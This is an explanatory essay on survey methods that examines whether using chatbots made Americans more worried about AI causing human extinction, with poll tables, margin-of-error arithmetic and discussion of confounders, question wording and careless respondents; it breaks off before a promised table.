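# Did using chatbots make people worry more about AI catastrophe? How to read the survey evidence

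## The question and the surveys that bear on it

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, pollsters in the United States and Britain have repeatedly asked the public whether artificial intelligence might destroy or gravely threaten humanity, and many people have said they are worried. One explanation is that people tried chatbots and what they saw frightened them. An early poll seems to support this. Between 7 and 11 April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Among those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

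Using AI may not be what made frequent users more worried than people who had never used it, because the two groups differed in other ways. In the same poll, YouGov found younger adults far more worried than older ones. If younger adults also use AI tools more, age alone could explain the whole difference. People who never used AI also worried less about some of the other extinction threats on YouGov's list, which ran from pandemics to asteroids and alien invasion, and a chatbot is an unlikely source of fear about those. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons, however, so frequent users were not simply people who worry about everything. Some people may also have heard alarming things about AI before they tried it.

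### From ChatGPT's release to the first polls

Pollsters were asking about AI and human survival well before ChatGPT existed. In spring 2015, Monmouth University asked 1,005 Americans by telephone how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Some worry therefore predates ChatGPT, and chatbot use can explain at most how the level of worry has changed since.

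OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. By January, more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). Monmouth University (2023) repeated its 2015 question with a new sample of 805 adults in the last week of January, before a Microsoft chatbot made news in February by telling a journalist to leave his wife.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Twelve days later YouGov asked 20,810 US adults about AI and the end of the human race, immediately after a question that quoted the letter's warnings. The smaller poll with the figures for users and non-users followed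 within the week. Also in April, Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) asked how often people had used applications such as ChatGPT or Bard, Google's rival chatbot, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran a poll to see whether YouGov's results would hold up. In May, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 adults whether AI could threaten the future of civilisation; Reason dates that poll to 16 May.

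The best-known warning came two weeks later, in a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

The polls are hard to interpret mainly because all of this happened in six months. An American answering YouGov in April 2023 might have used ChatGPT, read about the letter, or done both in the same week. Either could explain a rise in worry over those months, and their effects cannot be separated using the national figures.

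### Three readings

The argument that using chatbots raised worry assumes that watching a machine do something you thought it couldn't affects you more than hearing that machines are becoming capable. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, describes this happening to him in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away; he came to expect it in 5 to 20 years, and his concern grew through the winter and spring of 2023. Bengio is hardly a typical user, since he had already read the arguments about losing control of AI and could judge what the chatbot's fluency implied. But the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni noticed something similar among people at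 business events, who used to ask her what AI was and a year later were worried about whether it would "take over the world". In the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT one year on*, she attributes the change to ChatGPT, though she does not distinguish people who had used it from those who had only heard about it.

The opposite reading is that use lowered worry. People who work with a chatbot find that it is useful and that it makes things up, and either discovery could make talk of catastrophe seem remote. Before running an experiment on British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) registered the expectation that people who used ChatGPT would become more negative about AI, because they would see what it could do to their jobs. Their paper, *Rage Against the Machine?*, also gives a contrary argument that they had not registered, which is that use may reassure early adopters because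 they discover that they stand to gain. Both arguments are mainly about work, and applying them to human extinction takes a further step. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from OpenAI, defended gradual release partly because people could "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of its systems, which leaves open which of the two would weigh more.

The third reading is that using chatbots made little difference to worry about catastrophe. People can grow fond of a chatbot, or tired of it, without changing their views about machines that do not exist yet. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, arguing that a first conversation changes how people feel about that chatbot far more than how they feel about AI in general. If so, the worry in the polls must have another source, and the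 warnings about AI are the obvious candidate. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) pointed out that serious warnings about AI had not been on front pages a year earlier. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt goes further in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, blaming the spread of extinction fears on open letters, competition for headlines and half a billion dollars of philanthropic funding. However, she documents who published and who paid, and does not measure what the public thought before and after.

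More than one of these readings could be true at once. Using chatbots might alarm some people and reassure others, leaving average worry unchanged. In their review of the survey literature, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) observe that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can be more concerned about particular risks.

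### What a poll can and cannot show

The share of worried people was 63% among frequent users and 37% among people who never used AI. The raw gap is the difference between these shares before any adjustment, which is 26 percentage points. In relative terms, the share was about 70% larger among frequent users.

Part of any gap between two groups may be due to chance. A random sample rarely matches the country exactly. Statisticians call the mismatch sampling error and express its likely size as a margin of error. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and 95 samples in 100 will land within that distance of the true figure. In Pew Research Center's examples, a sample of about 1,067 people has a margin of 3 points either way, and a subgroup of 160 has a margin of 8. The gap between two groups is subject to sampling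 error in both, so with 160 people in each, its margin is about 11 points. By the same arithmetic, chance alone could plausibly produce a 26-point gap only if each group had fewer than about 30 members.

Real polls have somewhat larger margins of error than the formula gives. When a sample has too few young men, for example, the pollster counts each young man who did answer as more than one person. This weighting makes the result less stable. Monmouth's 805 interviews in January 2023 would have a margin of 3.5 points by the formula. After allowing for weighting and other design features, Monmouth reported a margin of 5.7 points, about what a simple random sample of 300 would give.

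The formula also assumes that chance picked the sample, and for many polls about AI it did not. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys. It first picks a random set of Americans from a large census survey, then finds volunteers who resemble them in age, race, education and so on, and finally weights the answers. A probability panel starts from the other end: the pollster picks people at random and invites them, as Pew Research Center does by mail. (Monmouth's telephone polls also relied on random selection, but for a single interview.)

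How much this matters became clear in December 2023, when an opt-in poll by YouGov and The Economist appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes how the figure was discredited. Pew put the same statement to its own panel a month later, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed. The higher figure probably came from "bogus respondents", who click through a survey for the payment without much regard for the truth. Pew has also asked people whether they had the credentials to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of the young respondents said yes. Opt-in polls can still be useful. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* notes that they were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election.

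Careless answers are a particular problem when comparing AI users with non-users, because they can create a gap where none exists. In a hypothetical survey, 300 users and 600 non-users answer honestly, and 40% of each group are worried. Another 100 people say yes to every question, so they are counted as worried users. The survey now shows that 220 of 400 users, or 55%, are worried, compared with 40% of non-users. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the people who weren't paying attention.

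### Why a gap is not yet an effect

Pollsters usually publish results as cross-tabulations, tables that split the answers to one question by the answers to another. Monmouth's 2015 tables, for instance, split worry about human survival by sex, age, education and how much people had heard about AI. Splitting by two things at once can lead to a completely different conclusion, as in this invented example with 1,000 people.

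| | Users who are worried | Non-users who are worried |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Older adults | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Everyone | 270 of 500 (54%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

The bottom row has a raw gap of 18 points, but users and non-users worry equally within both the young and old groups. The gap exists only because most users are young and the young worry more. Age is a confounder here, a trait that affects both whether people use chatbots and how much they worry. The adjusted gap is the gap that remains when an analyst compares users and non-users of the same age, education, sex and party. In this example it is zero. A confounder can also make the raw gap too small. If older people worried more and used chatbots less, the raw gap would understate the worry that use had caused.

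Even a perfect adjustment would not show whether worry or use came first. Worry could affect use (reverse causation). Suppose a man is worried by an article about the open letter and tries ChatGPT out of curiosity. A poll will count him as a worried user, although using ChatGPT did not cause his worry. If his neighbour reads the same article and decides never to use it, the poll will count the neighbour as a worried non-user. Cases like the man's widen the gap in worry between users and non-users, while cases like his neighbour's narrow it. A single poll cannot show how many there are of each.

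Researchers have two ways to do better. One is a panel study, which questions the same people more than once. (A pollster can also draw on a panel for years without asking anyone the same question twice, which is not a panel study.) Monmouth's polls in 2015 and 2023 questioned different people, so they could show whether opinion had changed across the country but not whose opinion had changed. If one person in ten became worried and another one in ten stopped worrying, the total would stay the same. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, followed the same Dutch respondents through 2023 and matched their answers with newspaper and news-site coverage of ChatGPT, to test whether the coverage had turned people against it. A panel study of chatbot use would ask people how worried they were before and after they started using one. It would show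 whether the worry came before or after the use, though something else that happened to the new users in between could still have changed their answers.

The other way is a randomised experiment, in which researchers decide at random who uses the chatbot. Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office-style tasks. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to do without it. Because nobody chose their group, prior worry cannot have affected who was in which, and any initial differences between the groups should be due to chance, whether in age, politics or traits that no one thought to ask about. The drawback is that the experience is short, lasting minutes in most such studies, whereas the question is about people who have used chatbots for months or years.

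An analyst who wants to know whether using chatbots made people worry therefore has to start by deciding which survey questions count as measures of worry about catastrophe and which count as measures of use, because a question about extinction and one about AI in daily life can get very different answers. She then compares users with non-users and checks how much of the gap remains after matching them on age, education, sex and party. If some of it remains, she uses panel studies to check whether use came before worry, and experiments to check whether use produces worry in people who did not choose it. Finally, she calculates how far such an effect would move the national figure. For example, if using a chatbot made an extra 10 people in every 100 users worried, and 30% of the country had used one, the national figure would rise by 3 points.

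## Choosing measures of worry and of chatbot use

In the first half of April 2023, the share of American adults who appeared worried about AI was 46%, 28%, 9% or 4%, depending on what pollsters asked. The gap between chatbot users and non-users could vary just as much by question.

The 46% is YouGov's figure for extinction concern. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the other three, all from one Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 adults on 14 April. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue updated until January 2024, gives the fullest account of the wording of the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023. Pew Research Center (2023) measured general concern that summer, and YouGov asked about the subject twice more in 2025.

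| Poll | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | How concerned they were by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April 2023 | How likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| Same poll | How much they worried, day to day, about AI's negative effects on their lives or on society | 28% a fair amount or more |
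| Same poll | The single most likely cause of human extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 9–15 May 2023 | Whether AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk | 61% agreed |
| Pew Research Center, 31 July–6 August 2023 | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel | 52% more concerned than excited |
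| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | Which things were "most likely to cause human extinction", choosing up to three | 16% chose robots or AI |
| YouGov, 4 December 2025 | How concerned they were that AI could pose a threat to humanity | 77% concerned, 39% very |

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, but accounts of what they were responding to differ. Reuters' news story, which BusinessWorld carried, said the 61% believed that AI "could threaten civilization". The summary that AI Impacts quotes refers instead to effects "so harmful that it would risk humankind's future". Under either wording, the item is about a threat to humanity. Someone who expected AI to leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship could agree with it and still tell YouGov that he wasn't concerned about the end of the human race.

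Majorities in other polls have also seen AI as a threat to humanity. In the same month, Quinnipiac found that 54% thought AI posed a danger to humanity and 31% thought it would be a benefit. Government Technology reports another poll, with statements much like those of Reuters and Ipsos, in which 58% feared that AI could put humankind's future at risk and 20% did not.

### Concern, likelihood and dread

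Elsey and Moss point out that people who told YouGov how concerned they were might have been reporting how probable extinction seemed, how terrible it would be, or how anxious the thought made them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still be very concerned because everyone would die. Another person might think it quite likely that machines will replace humanity in 10,000 years and not mind at all.

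In YouGov's second April poll, the share of people who thought a threat was likely sometimes differed from the share who were concerned about it. For example, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two figures were close, with 44% calling it likely and 46% concerned.

Elsey and Moss got much lower figures for likelihood when they set a time limit: 9% for the next 10 years and 22% for the next 50. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since "moderately likely" could imply a higher probability than YouGov's "somewhat likely". But the time frame clearly matters, because YouGov found that 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause, and 51% thought so for within a millennium.

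Perceived likelihood of catastrophe is arguably the better measure for testing whether chatbots frightened people. Bengio became worried because ChatGPT changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. An ordinary user who had a similar experience should come to think catastrophe more likely, whether or not she worries much about it.

When a survey asks for a probability, people take hints from the answer options. In March 2023, the British firm Public First asked Americans for the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. The typical American's estimate is unlikely to have risen fifteenfold in three months. Public First had offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest, so people with no firm view could have chosen it as a sensible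 middling answer.

People may also hide what they think. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents what percentage of other Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit the belief, or respondents may have overestimated how many others held it.

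### Naming a threat and listing its rivals

In its second poll, YouGov first asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without naming a threat, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 46% about AI doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race is concerned about the human race ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to rate a specific, easily pictured event above the broader category that contains it. Naming AI as a possible cause therefore probably creates some of the concern that polls record.

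Few people bring up AI unprompted. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked people to name extinction risks in their own words, about 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities.

Asking people to choose among rival threats lowers AI's figure for a different reason. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the 4% who chose AI exclude anyone who was terrified of both AI and nuclear war but slightly more afraid of nuclear war. In that poll, 42% chose nuclear war, and AI also ranked below climate change, asteroids and pandemics. YouGov's 16% for AI in August 2025 is not directly comparable with the 4%, because YouGov let people pick three causes instead of one and offered a longer list.

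A forced choice is still useful for comparing users with non-users. One in ten Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats. Such people, like careless respondents who say yes to everything, can inflate the gap in extinction concern between the two groups. A ranking avoids this kind of inflation because choosing AI uses up one of a respondent's picks.

The answer scale also matters. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters how concerned they were about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race. By AI Impacts' figures, 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned, a total of 76%, while 18% were not at all concerned. In April 2023 YouGov had found 46% concerned and 40% not, using a scale with fewer degrees of concern. The 77% from December 2025 need not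 mean that worry had risen by 31 points since April 2023, because a poll with a different wording had already found 76% in July 2023.

### YouGov's second attempt

Critics on social media and in the press suspected that YouGov's first April poll had itself made respondents worry about extinction. Before the extinction question, the poll asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then asked the question quoting the open letter's warnings.

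For the second poll, a few days later, YouGov dropped the intelligence question and moved the one about the letter to the end. It began by asking whether humanity would end at all, and when. Before asking about concern, it asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and it skipped the concern question for people who answered "impossible". It also listed AI with eight other threats. Concern barely changed. In the first poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, compared with 18% and 28% in the second.

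This is good evidence that the letter's language did not produce the 46%. It is weaker evidence that question order has no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects may have cancelled out. Dropping the warnings could have lowered concern while ten minutes of thinking about the end of the world raised it. The filter could only have lowered the total, since the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible were not asked whether they were concerned. The second poll had 1,000 people, so a real change of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

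In the same poll, YouGov ran a cleaner test of wording on a question about pausing AI development. It randomly gave people one of three versions: a bare question, one that included the fears raised in the letter, and one that also included the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, so the wording made little difference. A similar test of the extinction question would tell us far more than comparing two successive polls.

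The filter also matters for the 63% and 37% in the raw gap, which come from this second poll. If people who never used AI were more likely to call extinction by AI impossible, a smaller share of them would have been asked the concern question, and the gap would be wider than it would have been in the first poll.

### Why general concern is a poor substitute

Pew has put its question to large random samples since 2021, but it asks about AI "in daily life", and people have many everyday reasons to be concerned. In the same survey, 53% of those asked about privacy thought AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private, and 10% thought the reverse. In YouGov's poll of August 2025, 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created.

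Elsey and Moss used a regression to test how daily worry relates to fear of extinction. A regression is a statistical model that here estimates how strongly each of several factors is linked to worry while holding the others constant. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly linked to daily worry than expecting extinction within 50 years was. Someone who stopped worrying about AI at work after using a chatbot could therefore affect Pew's figure without changing her mind about human survival.

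Pew's measure of general concern can also leave out people who worry about catastrophe. People chose between being more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, and equally both, and 36% chose equally both in 2023. Someone who thinks AI might cure cancer or kill everyone belongs in that last group, which doesn't count towards general concern. Such people may also be especially likely to use a chatbot every day.

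Survey answers may also depend on what people picture when they hear "AI". Pew described it as something that learns human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, while Monmouth described "computers that can think for themselves", which sounds much more sinister. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, against 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Elsey and Moss suggest that Monmouth's description may account for some of the difference, though they also offered more answer options. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked Pew's panel what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were mentioned by 29%, and robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, by 8%.

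### Who counts as a user

Pollsters have defined use at least as variously as worry. The table gives the main definitions for which they have published national figures.

| Poll | Definition of use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, May 2023 | Having used a generative AI program such as ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E | About 1 in 6 |
| YouGov, June 2023 | How often people use "AI tools" | 41% at all, 42% never, 17% not sure |
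| Pew, July 2023 | Ever having used ChatGPT | 18% |
| Pew, August 2024 | Ever having used an AI chatbot | 33% |
| YouGov, December 2025 | Using AI in the past year | 35% weekly, 28% less often, 30% not at all |
| Pew, February 2026 | "Ever" using an AI chatbot, in the present tense | 49% |

The three polls from 2023 took place within about three months of each other. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), 41% of Americans said they used AI tools, more than twice the share who had tried a generative program in Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI and fear its potential to disrupt* (2023) or ChatGPT in Pew's survey. YouGov's volunteers may be keener on technology than most people, but the vagueness of "AI tools" probably explains more of the difference. One person in six could not say whether they used any, and someone who talks to a smart speaker might reasonably say yes without ever having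 used a chatbot.

Pew asks an even looser question, which can't measure chatbot use at all. It asks how often people "interact with" AI and doesn't offer "never" as an answer. In December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, 28% of Americans said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Seven months later, only 18% had ever used ChatGPT, so most of that 28% must have been thinking of something else.

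The figures of 63% and 37% also rely on YouGov's wording, "AI tools", and they exclude anyone who used such tools only rarely. If worry rises steadily with use, comparing the two extremes gives a larger gap than comparing everyone who has used AI with everyone who hasn't. Morning Consult used a different cutoff, asking about use of "any AI applications" in the past month. Someone who tried ChatGPT in January 2023, was frightened by it, and hadn't used AI since would count as a non-user in its April poll.

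Pew Research Center's change of wording in February 2026 raises the same problem. Before then, Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and only asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Now it has asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would answer yes to the old question and probably no to the new one. If some people stopped because the chatbot alarmed them, the new wording would move them from the users to the non-users, and the gap in worry between the two groups would shrink even if nobody had changed their mind.

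The old wording had the opposite weakness, because it grouped people who had tried a chatbot once with people who used one every day. How often people use chatbots matters if the effect builds up, and it varies widely. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of Americans used chatbots daily in 2026 and another quarter used them less often.

Asking whether people have heard of chatbots doesn't measure whether they use them. In July 2023, about 72% of Americans had heard at least a little about ChatGPT, but three-quarters of those had never used it. If people who had heard of it were more worried than the rest, news coverage could explain the difference just as easily as chatbot use.

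Claimed knowledge of AI is an even worse measure of chatbot use, because people grade themselves. In a YouGov poll in August 2025, 48% of Americans aged 65 and over said they understood what AI is a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 80% of those under 30. But about three-quarters of Americans in the older group told Pew six months later that they never used chatbots. If both polls are roughly right, at least a fifth of older Americans say they understand AI but never use chatbots.

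Even under a careful definition, some non-users have seen a good deal of AI. In February 2026, 60% of Americans said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% used chatbots. So at least 11% of adults read AI-written text but counted as non-users. Online polls may also miss some of the most worried non-users, because panels of internet volunteers include few people who rarely go online. Elsey and Moss found that such people tended to be more concerned about AI.

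To test whether chatbots made people fear catastrophe, a poll needs to ask about worry over catastrophe and about use of AI tools that are at least mainly chatbots. None of the polls in the two tables paired a question about extinction within a set period with one that separated current users, former users and people who had never started, so the usable pairings are compromises.

| Measure of worry | Measure of use | Can the pairing answer the question? |
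|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of extinction within a set time | Chatbot use: current, past or never, and how often | Yes; the best pairing, if a pollster asked both |
| Extinction concern | How often people use AI tools | Yes, roughly; concern mixes likelihood with dread, and "AI tools" covers more than chatbots |
| Threat-to-humanity item | AI use in the past year | Partly; the threat need not be extinction |
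| AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | How often people use AI tools | Partly; it compares how users and non-users rank AI, not how much they worry |
| General concern | Any measure of chatbot use | No; the concern may be about jobs or privacy |
| Any measure of worry | Having heard of ChatGPT, claimed knowledge, or "interacting with" AI | No; none of these establishes that a person has used a chatbot |

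## Comparing the answers of users and non-users

In April 2023, Americans who often used AI tools were far more worried about human extinction than those who never used them. In 2025 and 2026, users were more hopeful than non-users about what AI would do to society. Both findings may be right, since a person can expect AI to benefit her and still fear that it will end in disaster. But pollsters have published far more comparisons of the two groups' hopes than of their fears about extinction, and the evidence that users fear catastrophe more comes largely from one poll.

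### Users, non-users and extinction

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. YouGov has since repeated the extinction question in polls that also asked about use. The share concerned was 39% in March 2024, 36% in December 2024, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025.

YouGov's articles on those four polls do not compare users with non-users on extinction, although the same people answered questions about both AI use and extinction. In March and June 2025, YouGov did report weekly users' answers to other questions. Users were mostly early adopters in the spring of 2023, but by June 2025 about a third of Americans used AI tools every week. The gap between users and non-users in worry about extinction may have grown, shrunk or reversed over that period.

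Other pollsters' headline figures on catastrophe also combine users and non-users. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The Argument, the magazine that ran that poll, makes its full cross-tabulations available only to paying readers. A widely quoted AP-NORC result from October 2026, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), is about the speed of AI development and doesn't measure fear of catastrophe.

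The closest thing to a later comparison of users and non-users groups people by how much they say they know about AI. In December 2024, YouGov found that 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it causing human extinction, compared with 36% of all Americans. The 36% includes the first group, which made up 12% of the sample, so the figure for everyone else was about 34% and the gap was about 15 points. But that group was only about 133 of the 1,110 respondents, and the margin of error on the gap is roughly 12 points after allowing for weighting, so the true difference could be very small.

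It is also unclear what the self-declared experts have in common. The Future of Life Institute (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI and also asked them to rate it. High scorers were more willing to accept that advanced AI carries risks, while frequent users and people who rated their own knowledge as advanced tended to answer more like low scorers. The institute campaigns on these risks, so it has an interest in showing that informed people share its concern. Still, its result suggests that claiming to know a lot may reflect confidence as much as knowledge, and confident people may also give stronger answers about extinction.

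### How much of the gap could be chance

YouGov did not report how many frequent users and never-users it interviewed in April 2023, so any margin of error for the 26-point gap depends on assumed group sizes. Two other polls from that spring give a rough guide. In June, 20% of YouGov's respondents used AI tools at least weekly and 42% never did. In the first week of April, Morning Consult counted 355 weekly users among 2,203 adults, or 16%, and 1,471 people who had not used an AI application in the past month. (Morning Consult's questions also covered AI as an existential threat, and its tables list weekly users and non-users separately, so YouGov's is not the only comparison from that month.)

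Suppose, then, that YouGov's 1,000 respondents included 200 frequent users and 420 never-users. The margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 200 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 420),

which comes to about 8 points. Weighting adds to this. YouGov's June sample of 2,000 had a margin of 2.6 points, when the simple formula would give 2.2, so real margins are about a fifth larger. That makes the margin on the gap about 10 points, and the true gap probably lies somewhere between 16 and 36.

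If only 100 of YouGov's respondents were frequent users, the margin of error would be about 12 or 13 points, still only half the size of the gap. Chance could plausibly explain the whole gap only if there were about 20 or fewer frequent users, or 2% of the sample. That is hard to believe, because 9% of YouGov's June respondents used AI tools every day. So there was almost certainly some difference between the people on YouGov's panel who used AI tools often and those who never did. The size of the difference is much less certain, and a gap of 16 points would leave less than half as much to explain as a gap of 36.

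### The other threats on YouGov's list

In the same poll, 70% of frequent users and 69% of never-users were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. An analyst can use this comparison to adjust for any general tendency of one group to answer more anxiously. The share who were concerned was 26 points higher among frequent users for AI and 1 point higher for nuclear weapons, so 25 points of the AI gap seem to be specific to AI.

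That subtraction only works if general anxiety would have raised both answers equally, and nuclear weapons are a poor comparison. After eighty years, most people have settled views on them. More than two-thirds of never-users were already concerned about them, which left little room for a higher share among frequent users. Human extinction caused by AI was a new and strange idea to most people in April 2023, and respondents who take strange ideas seriously would be more likely to express concern about it even if they had never used a chatbot.

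Asteroids would make a better comparison, because they are also an unfamiliar threat that most people had not worried much about, and using a chatbot could hardly change anyone's view of the danger they pose. Overall, 37% were concerned about an asteroid impact, not far below the 46% for AI. YouGov reported that never-users were also less concerned about some of the other threats, but didn't name them or give figures. If frequent users were, say, 15 points more concerned than never-users about asteroids, only 11 points of the 26-point AI gap would be specific to AI, whereas all 26 would be if the two groups were equally concerned about asteroids. Age differences hint that some of the gap may not be specific to AI, since young and old adults differed about as much on asteroids and alien invasion as on AI, though not at all on nuclear weapons.

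The nuclear comparison therefore shows only that frequent users did not worry more about every threat. They may still have found unusual threats more believable.

### People who weren't sure

If a poll reports only the share of people who are worried, readers can't tell how many of the rest are not worried and how many have no opinion. Someone who had never used AI by April 2023 might well have had no opinion about whether it would kill everyone. If never-users answered "not sure" more often than frequent users, the share who were worried would be lower among never-users (37% versus 63%) even if the people with opinions were equally worried in both groups.

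There is good evidence that chatbot users are more likely to have an opinion about AI. On all three versions of the question about pausing AI development in YouGov's April poll, frequent users were at least as likely as the general public to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. About a fifth of the whole sample took no side.

In a more recent poll, "not sure" answers clearly produced a gap between users and non-users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed a probability panel twice in 2026. Annenberg's *Topline Report* (2026) divides people by how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Non-users had never done so, while heavy users had done so "many times" or "almost every day". In the February–March survey, 45% of heavy users and 37% of non-users expected AI to have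 a negative effect on US competition with China, but 40% of non-users and only 27% of heavy users weren't sure. Among people who gave an opinion, 62% of each group expected a negative effect.

The same thing could have happened with extinction. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, about 13% of people were neither concerned nor unconcerned. The total for concern was the same in the second poll, so it is reasonable to assume the same 13% there. If 20% of never-users and 5% of frequent users had no opinion, which is compatible with 13% overall, then among people with an opinion, 46% of never-users and 66% of frequent users were concerned, and the gap falls from 26 points to 20.

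Suppose, as an extreme case, that every unsure person in the poll was a never-user. Never-users made up 42% of the sample, so about 31% of them would have been unsure, and 54% of the other never-users would have been concerned. The share concerned would still be 9 points higher among frequent users, though a gap that small could be due to chance. On any realistic assumption, "not sure" answers explain some of the gap, but less than half of it. YouGov could settle the matter by publishing the share of each group who were *not* concerned.

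Removing unsure people can also widen a gap. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be negative. Non-users were also more likely to be unsure (23%, compared with 5% of heavy users). Counting only people with an opinion doubles the gap from 12 points to 24.

### Careless answers

In an opt-in poll, people who carelessly answer yes to every question are counted as worried users. Pew found such respondents especially common among people who gave their age as under 30. Young adults also used AI more, so careless answers would be more common among users than non-users.

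We can use the nuclear figures to test whether carelessness could have produced the entire gap. If attentive frequent users were as worried as never-users (37% about AI and 69% about nuclear weapons) and careless ones expressed concern about everything, about 41% of frequent users would have to be careless to bring the AI figure up to 63%. Their answers would also have raised concern about nuclear weapons to about 82%, but YouGov found 70%.

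The explanation could still hold, but only under strange assumptions. Attentive frequent users might have been much less worried about nuclear weapons than never-users, at about 49% instead of 69%, with careless answers making up exactly the difference. Or some careless respondents might have answered at random, lowering the nuclear figure, while others raised it. That would produce the published numbers only if nearly four-fifths of frequent users answered carelessly in one of these two ways.

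A smaller amount of careless answering is plausible. If one frequent user in ten expressed concern about everything, about 59% of the rest would be concerned about AI and 67% about nuclear weapons, and the AI gap would fall from 26 points to 22. Also allowing for unsure people could bring the real difference down to the high teens.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, is based on telephone interviews with 1,397 randomly selected adults. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. So people who say they know a lot about AI can give more worried answers even in a poll that doesn't use a paid panel. But Quinnipiac asked about concern in general, and the two groups differed mostly in how strongly they expressed it. When the somewhat concerned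 are included, the figures are 79% and 70%, and the two groups in the middle were higher than both, at 83%.

### Users are more hopeful about AI in general

The raw gap between users and non-users is reversed for questions about AI's overall effects. The table shows the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on society (YouGov) or on the United States over the next 10 years (Annenberg). YouGov compared people who used AI tools at least weekly with everyone else, including occasional users.

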